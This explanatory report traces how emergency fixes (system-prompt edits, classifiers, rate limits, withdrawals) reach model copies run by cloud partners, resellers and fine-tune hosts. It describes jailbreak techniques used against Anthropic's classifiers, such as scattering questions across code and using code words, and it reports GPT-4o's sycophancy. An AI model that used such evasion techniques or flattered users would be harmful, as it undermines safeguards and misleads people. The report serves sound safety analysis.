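# Which emergency fixes to an AI model reach resold and fine-tuned copies

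## Where copies of a model run, and who can change them

A large language model, such as the one behind Claude or ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training produces the weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A copy is a set of weights that is installed somewhere and can answer requests. The developer, the company that trained the model (Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for GPT), runs its own copies. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run others. Customers also order specially trained variants, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

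Flaws in a model often come to light after release. For example, users find a wording that gets past the safeguards, or the model turns out to help with something it should refuse. Training a corrected model is slow, so the developer usually starts with quicker fixes, such as rewriting the instructions that accompany each request, tightening a filter, lowering usage limits or closing accounts. These fixes mostly change the service around the model and leave its weights alone. A copy served by another company has a different service around it, which the developer may be unable to change. A fix therefore takes effect on some copies after a delay and may never take effect on others.

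### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a law firm has built a contract-checking tool on Claude, and a lawyer pastes in a lease and asks about the break clause.

The firm's application handles the text first. It puts a system prompt in front of the lawyer's question, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The prompt might tell the model to review commercial leases under English law. The firm wrote the prompt and can change it in minutes. In Anthropic's own chat app, Anthropic writes the system prompt.

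The application then sends everything to an endpoint, a network address where a company accepts requests for the model. The company that runs the endpoint normally checks whether the key belongs to a paying customer and whether that customer has used up its rate limit, the amount of use allowed in a given period. Two companies can also share this work, as they do for Claude Platform on AWS, which customers buy through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS handles login and access control, while Anthropic sets the rate limits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*.

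Next, the request may go through a classifier, a smaller automated system that looks for harmful content and can block it. The user may still get an answer through a fallback, which is a switch to another model. When AWS announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health would go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The company that operates the servers can usually change the classifier's settings, even if another company built the classifier.

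The request then reaches the serving software, which loads the weights onto processors, queues incoming requests and sends back the answer as the model produces it. Only someone with administrative control of the machines can alter this software. Requests don't change the weights; Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, with no prompts or answers stored in the model. To change the weights, someone must train a new set and someone must install it, and these may be different companies.

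A classifier may also check the answer on its way back, and the operator may log the exchange so that software or staff can look for misuse later. (Under zero data retention, the operator stores neither prompts nor answers after serving the request.) The law firm's application can filter or rewrite the answer before the lawyer reads it. So if the firm buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic controls everything from the endpoint to the log, and the firm controls what its application does before sending the prompt and after receiving the answer.

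### The 2023 toolkit and what it left out

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) systematically list what a developer can do about a dangerous model already in service. They wrote the paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and based their procedure on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. The list draws heavily on an appendix that Shevlane and colleagues published the same year.

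Emergency fixes fall into five groups. User restrictions block particular people or admit only approved ones. Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, outputs, end users or applications. Capability restrictions include filtering the model's outputs, reducing how much text it can take in at once, and withdrawing a fine-tune, a version trained further on a customer's data. Use-case restrictions prohibit high-stakes applications or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power and destroying the model.

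Only two of the list's twenty entries produce different weights. One is training a dangerous capability out of the model, and the other is making a narrower version of the model for a particular application. Even the first may leave the capability in place. According to a note in the paper, one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. Nearly all the other entries work through accounts, limits, filters and machines, so they require someone who controls them.

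O'Brien and colleagues therefore urge developers to keep control of access to their models and to take particular care where a partner holds the weights. They also want developers to agree on these corrections in advance in their contracts with downstream users, because a sudden restriction can break a customer's product. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model that many other products rely on.

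Three years on, the paper's list of fixes mostly needs additions. It omits editing the system prompt, which is probably the quickest change of all. The paper treats fallback mainly as a plan for when a service goes down, whereas Fable 5 launched with a fallback that works on single requests. The larger change is in who runs the copies. A leading model in 2026 is often sold through several operators, each with its own accounts, filters and logs. Partners already ran some copies in 2023 (Microsoft was hosting OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud), and the paper allows for an upstream party other than the developer, but its two opening scenarios each have one company offering one model through one interface.

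For each measure and each copy, we therefore need to know where the measure runs, who can change it there, and who sees the traffic. A developer that receives no prompts or logs may not learn that people are abusing a copy or that its fix has failed. Control can differ even between two services that offer the same model. For example, Anthropic manages rate limits on Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS manages them on Amazon Bedrock, its own service for running models from many developers. Anthropic can therefore halve a customer's allowance on Claude Platform on AWS by itself, but has to ask AWS to do so on Bedrock.

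### The kinds of copy

The developer runs every measure in its own apps and its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests), and can change any of them at will. It also sees the traffic, unless it has agreed not to store any.

A developer-operated endpoint sold through a cloud company comes close to this. One example is Claude Platform on AWS, which launched in May 2026 according to InfoQ (2026). AWS handles login, access control and billing, but the models run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, and the customer's data may leave AWS. Anthropic keeps separate capacity for the service, so its customers' requests don't compete with requests to Anthropic's own API. The model names and launch dates are the same as on that API, and most new features arrive without a separate integration step. Safety fixes probably arrive the same way, though Anthropic's documentation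 makes commitments only about models and features.

With a partner-operated endpoint, the cloud company installs and runs its own copy of the model, and the developer is a supplier. Bedrock is the main example below.

In a hosted fine-tune, a customer supplies training data, and the cloud company or the developer trains a variant of the model and serves it. The host often stores the changes as an adapter, a small set of added weights kept separate from the base model. Microsoft reserves each fine-tune on its service for the customer who supplied the data, and that customer can delete it at any time. Microsoft runs its filters on the prompts and answers of both fine-tuned and base models, so a fix made in the surrounding service can reach a fine-tune even when a new version of the base model does not.

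An isolated installation runs on a network with no connection to the public internet, as in classified government work. The developer cannot change anything there remotely, so someone has to carry the fix in, and the network's owner decides whether and when to apply it.

When someone downloads a model's weights, the developer does not control any layer of that copy. The person who downloaded them chooses the system prompt, can leave out the classifier and keeps any logs. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models.

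### Inside Amazon Bedrock

AWS documents in unusual detail how it keeps model providers out of Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, every AWS Region (a geographical cluster of data centres) that offers Bedrock has one Model Deployment Account for each model provider. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. After the provider delivers a model to AWS, Bedrock makes a full copy of the provider's inference and training software inside the account. The provider cannot enter the account, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers.

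"Claude on Bedrock" refers to a set of installations, at least one for each Region where AWS has deployed it. AWS launched Fable 5 in two Regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. When Anthropic changes the serving software on its own machines, the Bedrock installations keep running the old software until they are updated separately. AWS does not explain on its data-protection page how later changes reach these installations, but since Anthropic has no access to them, the only plausible route is for Anthropic to deliver the changes and AWS to install them.

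AWS has since restricted its own staff's access too. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which AWS published in December 2025, describes Mantle, a newer serving engine for Bedrock. No AWS employee can sign in to the machines under Mantle, and AWS has left out the usual tools for doing so, such as Secure Shell. Operators administer the system through automation and restricted interfaces, and AWS verifies a signature on every update to the inference software before the update goes into service. The design is meant to protect customers' data and seems well suited to that. It also prevents engineers from logging in to edit a running machine, so even an urgent fix to the serving software has to go through the release process. At launch, customers could call Fable 5 through either Mantle or Bedrock's older runtime endpoint, so a change to the serving software might have to go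 into both.

AWS also sees customers' prompts and outputs, if anyone does. When Fable 5 launched, customers had to let AWS share them with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does any human review and the provider receives nothing.

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every user of its own API without another company's help, but on Bedrock it would have to ask Amazon to withdraw them. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, for a small group of vetted customers. The 2023 toolkit calls withdrawing a model from every user a full market removal, the most drastic measure short of shutting the model down.

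### Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI models

Google sells Claude in two forms. Google Cloud presents "Claude Models (Google managed)" as the choice for keeping data processing inside Google's boundary, and "Claude Models (Anthropic managed)" as the way to get Anthropic's own platform features with a Google login and bill. In the Google-managed version, Google sets the rate limits and governs data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google also sets the retirement dates for old models, which can differ from Anthropic's. So if Anthropic withdraws an old model, along with its flaws, from its own API, Google's copy may stay in service for a while or may already have been retired.

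Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* explains that the Anthropic-managed version also runs on Google's cloud. Google's data centres hold both versions, but Anthropic operates this one, so the company that owns the data centre doesn't necessarily control the model.

Anthropic continued to run Claude on Microsoft Foundry, the part of Azure where customers choose and deploy AI models, after Azure began hosting a version of it in 2026. On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS runs Claude. While Claude in Foundry was in preview, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Azure supplied only access and billing, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The Azure-hosted version arrived with the general release on 29 June 2026, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Microsoft stated at the time that Anthropic operates the inference (the running of the model) and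 is the data processor, the company that handles customers' data on their behalf.

This was still true in late November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options, one on Azure's machines and one on Anthropic's, both operated by Anthropic. The Azure option covers some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. The most capable models, Fable and Mythos, are available only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Even with the Azure option, Anthropic can review content that its safety systems flag, which stays on Azure, and the classifiers' scores go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. Models are retired on Anthropic's schedule. Microsoft still has a role in the account check, since customers manage access through Azure and can apply there for higher rate limits.

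Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models in Foundry, and it states that they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. OpenAI cannot see the prompts. Microsoft's filters check requests and answers as they pass, its authorised employees do any human review of suspected abuse, and it can throttle or suspend a customer. So if a company has Claude and GPT on the same Azure bill, Anthropic can change the Claude service directly, but a change that OpenAI makes to its own service does not reach the GPT copy until Microsoft makes the change too.

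OpenAI's models came to Bedrock more recently, starting with a limited preview that Amazon (2026) announced on 28 April 2026. GPT-6 Astra was on general sale there by 8 September. OpenAI describes this as an AWS-managed deployment in which AWS controls account access, regional availability and billing. It says that AWS does not share the content of requests with OpenAI under the two retention settings it discusses. The arrangement thus resembles the one for Claude on Bedrock. Amazon has offered ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on Bedrock since July, and in August it began offering eligible customers a version called Daybreak Blue, with safeguards calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work. Tightening the safeguards on the ordinary version would not necessarily tighten them on Daybreak Blue.

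These were the arrangements in the second half of 2026:

| Offering | Who operates the copy | Where it runs | The other company's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic-managed infrastructure | AWS: login, access control, billing |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Google: login, billing |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure | Microsoft: login, access control, billing |
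| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Microsoft: login, access control, billing |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Anthropic: supplies the model and its software |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google Cloud | Anthropic: supplies the model |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Azure | OpenAI: supplies the model |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | OpenAI: supplies the model |

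### Resold access and resold copies

A reseller, in the narrow sense, has no copy of the model. It forwards its customers' requests to someone else's endpoint and adds a margin to the bill. The law firm's software supplier may well be one. People also loosely describe all these cloud companies as reselling Claude or GPT, but the narrow sense is more useful for working out how far a fix reaches. AWS, for example, runs the copy whose answers it sells on Bedrock.

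A reseller that sells only access to a model has no separate copy of the weights to repair. If Anthropic tightens a classifier on its own API, the change applies to the next request the reseller forwards there, and the reseller doesn't have to do anything or even know about it. But a reseller may use Bedrock instead, in which case its customers get whatever AWS has installed. Some buyers use more than one source, and Anthropic tells customers of Claude Platform on AWS that they can spread their work across platforms and switch when one fails. A user of such a product could get answers from a corrected copy before an outage and from an uncorrected one afterward, with nothing on the screen to show the change.

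Resale also makes it harder for the endpoint's operator to identify users, because the operator sees one account with perhaps thousands of people behind it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that paying users are easy to identify, but that users of a downstream application may be hard to tell apart unless the company in the middle checks identities and shares what it finds. Without that help, the operator can block a suspicious request when it arrives, but stopping the person who keeps sending them may require suspending the reseller's account, which also cuts off every other customer behind it.

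## System-prompt changes

Developers often try rewriting the system prompt first, because this fix doesn't require anyone to train or install a model. For each request, a language model reads the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far, as a single run of text and continues from there. In Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, the system prompt was whatever text came before the marker that opens the user's first turn, according to *Claude*, programmer Simon Willison's note on Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic promised that the model would follow instructions there more closely than later ones.

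Changing the system prompt leaves the model's weights the same. Someone edits the stored text, and the next request carries the new wording. Undoing the edit is just as quick. System prompts can be very long. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* counts 16,739 words in the one Claude's app used at one point, with tool descriptions taking up the most space, and 2,218 in the one for o4-mini in ChatGPT. An emergency fix may change only a sentence or two.

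### Who writes the prompt

A prompt edit reaches the products whose system prompt the model's developer writes. Anthropic publishes core prompts for claude.ai and its apps, and its *System prompts* warns that updates to them "do not apply to the Claude API". The law firm with the contract-checking tool writes its own prompt, so Anthropic's edit would not change the tool. The firm can also add instructions partway through a conversation, as Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes. If Anthropic finds a sentence that suppresses a flaw, it can recommend the sentence to API customers, but each of them has to add it to their own prompt and test it. Customers who call Claude on Bedrock or Google Cloud must do the same, because who wrote the application matters more for this measure than who runs the copy.

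OpenAI's announcements show the same division. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 by updating the system prompt, and it explained the change in terms of ChatGPT's settings. Its next update to that model, in February, apparently changed the model itself and went to both ChatGPT and the API.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has made a prompt fix. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when search is turned on.

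OpenAI can also add its own text before an API customer's prompt. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer. He then added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the right date in French. Hidden text was evidently supplying the date, and his prompt had not replaced it. In *TO OPENAI* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer shared what appears to be the wording. It tells the model that it is running behind an API and should avoid heavy formatting unless someone asks for it. Another forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, has similar text for GPT-5.2, including an instruction not to open with phrases such as "Great question".

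Users got the models to reveal these texts, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the date test is hard to explain without them. OpenAI could presumably add an emergency instruction the same way for everyone who calls its API, though on Azure and Bedrock it would need Microsoft or AWS to add the text. The known examples concern dates, formatting and tone, and customers resented even those because they interfered with applications and tests. Anthropic seems to add less. Claude Skills Guide's *Claude Tool Use Hidden Token Costs (2026)*, an unofficial guide, puts the addition at about 346 tokens (words or parts of words) when a customer lets Claude use tools.

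### ChatGPT, April 2025

The clearest case of a system-prompt edit used as an emergency fix followed an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that on Tuesday 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote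 that all free users had the old version again and that paying users would follow.

The prompt edit reached users a day or two before the rollback was complete. The rollback was fast for a weight change, because OpenAI still had the old weights and did not need to train new ones.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses leaked copies of both prompts. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the sycophancy and that the new wording was a temporary workaround. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had implied that the old prompt was the cause when he announced the edit as an antidote to a system message with unintended effects.

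The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and it believes that together these weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that sycophancy acquired this way sits in the weights and that prompting alone can't easily reverse it. OpenAI said its system-prompt edit relieved much of the problem, but it published no measurement.

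The effect on API customers is less clear. OpenAI offered them an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, for whichever model ChatGPT was using, as Willison had explained that March. The Decoder reported during the April episode that the alias still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, so applications that used it probably got the sycophantic weights. They would not have got Sunday night's prompt edit, because they supplied their own prompts, and would have had to wait for OpenAI to move the alias back. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, describes the rollback only "in ChatGPT", and the company's release notes for 25 and 29 April don't mention the API. Customers who had chosen a dated version of GPT-4o, which stays fixed, should have noticed no change.

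Neither of OpenAI's two statements mentions Azure. Microsoft ran its own copies of OpenAI's models on Azure, so the faulty update could have reached customers there only if Microsoft had installed it, which is unlikely because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If it had, Sunday's edit to ChatGPT's prompt would not have helped Azure customers.

### Grok, May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, the Grok account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok, said the next day that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation. The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

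On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI deleted the published prompt's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Four days later it said that an update to the software that feeds the bot had restored some discarded instructions for about 16 hours, including one not to worry about offending the politically correct. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and it removed the old code.

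Microsoft began offering Grok 3 on Azure on 19 May, after the first incident, so that incident could not have affected a copy there. By July both Microsoft and Oracle were selling access to Grok models. The bad instructions were in the prompt for the bot on X, and customers on those clouds wrote their own prompts, so neither the instructions nor the fix should have reached them. The fix also didn't make the model any less likely to follow such instructions. A cloud customer who wrote similar ones might have got similar answers, and xAI could not have corrected that customer's prompt.

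### Claude Code, spring 2026

Claude Code is a coding agent that programmers install on their computers. It works on their files and sends requests to Claude, and Anthropic ships the system prompt with the program. On 16 April 2026, when it launched Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to that prompt to shorten answers. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail.

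According to Anthropic's post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the new system-prompt line. While investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in version 2.1.116, released on 20 April. It had written the line with Opus 4.7 in mind, but Claude Code had also sent it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

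The API was unaffected because other applications did not include that line. But Claude Code can send requests to Claude on Bedrock or Google Cloud. Programmers who used it that way would still have got both the bad line and the repair from Anthropic, and AWS and Google, which ran the model, did not have to do anything. Programmers who stayed on an older version of Claude Code, or whose employers held back updates, would presumably have kept the bad line after 20 April, even if their requests went straight to Anthropic's servers.

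Two other changes, neither of them to a prompt, also caused complaints. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that Claude Code sends with each request to control how long the model thinks. It reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug, which it fixed on 10 April. The overlapping faults affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A developer can edit a prompt in minutes, but only after identifying it as the problem.

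InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) also reports a Reddit user's claim that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the announced fix. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", don't come from the line Anthropic removed, so both accounts may be right.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout. These precautions are sensible for routine edits, but they would remove much of the speed that makes prompt edits useful in an emergency, and Anthropic describes no exception for urgent fixes.

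### How much a prompt can fix

Recent measurements suggest that a system prompt can suppress some flaws almost completely, though with drawbacks. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, ran eight models under an ordinary system prompt and again under one that told them to prioritise accuracy. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from failing 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra from 27.4% to 3.1%.

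The study also included 110 scenarios in which the right response was to give the user some validation. The accuracy prompt made all eight models worse on these, five of them significantly. Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. Nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild, but about half of the new failures were severe. A developer who tested only for flattery would have considered the fix a success. Anthropic made much the same mistake with its word limits, which had passed its first round of tests.

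Changing the system prompt also leaves a trained habit in place. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to the training for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and the mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

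OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back. The command works because Codex keeps a copy of its instructions in a file on the user's computer. Removing the goblin instruction is harmless, but a user could remove a safety instruction just as easily.

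Sometimes a later model makes the patch unnecessary. When Anthropic moved Claude's app to Opus 4.7, it dropped a line about avoiding emotes from the system prompt. Willison presumed this was because the new model no longer had the habit. Until then, the fix works only where the prompt includes the instruction. A company that builds its own coding agent on GPT-5.5 doesn't get Codex's goblin instruction and would have to write its own.

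## Input and output classifiers

A system prompt works only if the model follows it, and users can get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model ignore its instructions or safety training. A classifier checks the text separately, so it can block a forbidden answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the model. The company that runs the classifier can also tighten it without retraining the model. But the change takes effect only where that classifier runs, and the developer doesn't run the classifier for every copy.

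### From request to refusal

Suppose a programmer pastes her own code into an application built on Fable 5 and asks for help finding security holes. An input classifier checks the request before the main model receives it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic by further training a language model for this one task. The software wraps the request in a template that describes the task, and the classifier returns a score, roughly the probability that the request is harmful. If the operator has set a threshold of 0.6, the software passes the request to the main model at a score of 0.3 and blocks it at 0.7.

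The main model writes its answer one token at a time, and users expect to see the text as it appears, so an output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, the classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate passes the threshold, the software cuts the answer off, though the user may already have read the beginning.

Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier for this by labelling whole answers as harmful or harmless and having it predict the label from every partial version of each answer. At first they graded each prediction separately. Over the first three quarters of training, they shifted towards grading the highest score so far, because in live use a single score above the threshold stops the answer.

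When a classifier blocks the programmer's request, her application receives a response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The response counts as a success at the network level, so software that monitors for errors will miss a surge in refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and everything else.

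### Missed harms and false alarms

A hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. With the threshold at 0.8, its classifier catches 80 of the harmful requests and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, about 500. The operator hears of a new jailbreak and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The classifier now catches 95 harmful requests but blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, about 4,000. For each additional harmful request it catches, it blocks roughly 230 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, most blocked requests are harmless at either threshold.

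A classifier's threshold is a stored number, so an operator can change it quickly. Retraining the classifier takes longer, but it can raise the scores of one new kind of attack without raising other scores as much. Retraining may still increase false positives. The cyber classifier that Anthropic retrained in June 2026 flagged harmless coding requests more often than its predecessor.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed at most 0.5% extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats.

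According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then tends to unlock only the probably harmless material in the margin. The stricter blocking also applies to Bedrock customers, who see refusal rates "materially higher than on previous Claude models", according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

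Anthropic also uses pricing to discourage attackers. In June 2026, a refusal was free if it came before the model had written anything. Anthropic now charges for such refusals in three categories (biology, competing AI models and extracted reasoning), so that large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards cost money. It chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them. Cybersecurity refusals that come before any output are still free.

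### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers are trained using a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked items include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed items include explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each item. Software then creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and the classifiers are trained on the results. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

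To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively took part. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all such questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of one from a model without safeguards. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody submitted a report that answered all ten.

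The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, far too much for a commercial service. Sharma and colleagues then trained a pair of classifiers that used less computing power and had a much longer list of permitted topics, to guard against chemical-weapons requests only. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts unlike those in the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from claude.ai, and the computing power needed rose by 23.7%. However, the bounty hunters had attacked the prototype and not this version. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, about 1.74% of claude.ai traffic triggered false alarms.

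Further attacks exposed weaknesses in the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and had the model put it back together. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that checked it without the request. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the output also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

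The successor uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks all traffic and passes on only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the main model's internal state.

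| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

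A jailbreak counts as high-risk here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight.

The fall in overhead is large and fairly certain. The gain in security is harder to judge, because one discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the old pair's measured rate of 0.019. The guarded model, some of the questions and the payment rules also changed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

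### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score for that token. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token would not get a whole answer flagged, and used a running average in deployment.

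A probe needs little computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. In an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The two also make different mistakes, so they work better together than alone. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in December 2025, the probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges gave the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

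The probe has to run on the machines that run the model, because the activations exist only in their memory. An application that calls the model gets back only text, and reconstructing the activations from that text requires running the same weights again. In the 46-layer example, running the probe elsewhere would mean sending out nearly 190,000 numbers for every token. A classifier that reads only text is much easier to move because it needs only the request and the answer.

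A probe trained on Sonnet 4.5's activations would also not work on another model's, so the developer has to train a new one for each model. Whoever runs the copy, which on Bedrock would be AWS, has to build the probe into the serving software.

### Developer, partner or customer

If Anthropic runs the classifier on its own servers, it can change the classifier without asking anyone, and the new version also applies to requests that come through resellers. The same should be true of the copies that Anthropic operates inside other companies' clouds, such as Claude in Microsoft Foundry, although Anthropic may have to update each installation separately.

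A developer's classifier can still protect a model that a partner runs, but the partner has to install it. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff can't enter the Bedrock machines, yet AWS documents blocking classifiers for cybersecurity and biology on its own copy of Fable 5. These classifiers can refuse a request at the start or stop an answer partway through. The sample refusal in AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* cites a breach of Anthropic's Usage Policy. Anthropic almost certainly supplied the classifiers, but AWS runs them, so an improved version can't take effect there until AWS installs it.

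A working classifier can also be installed incorrectly. During the prototype's bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which had released up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. A partner that connects the same classifier to its own serving software could introduce a similar fault, and the developer wouldn't find it by testing its own endpoint.

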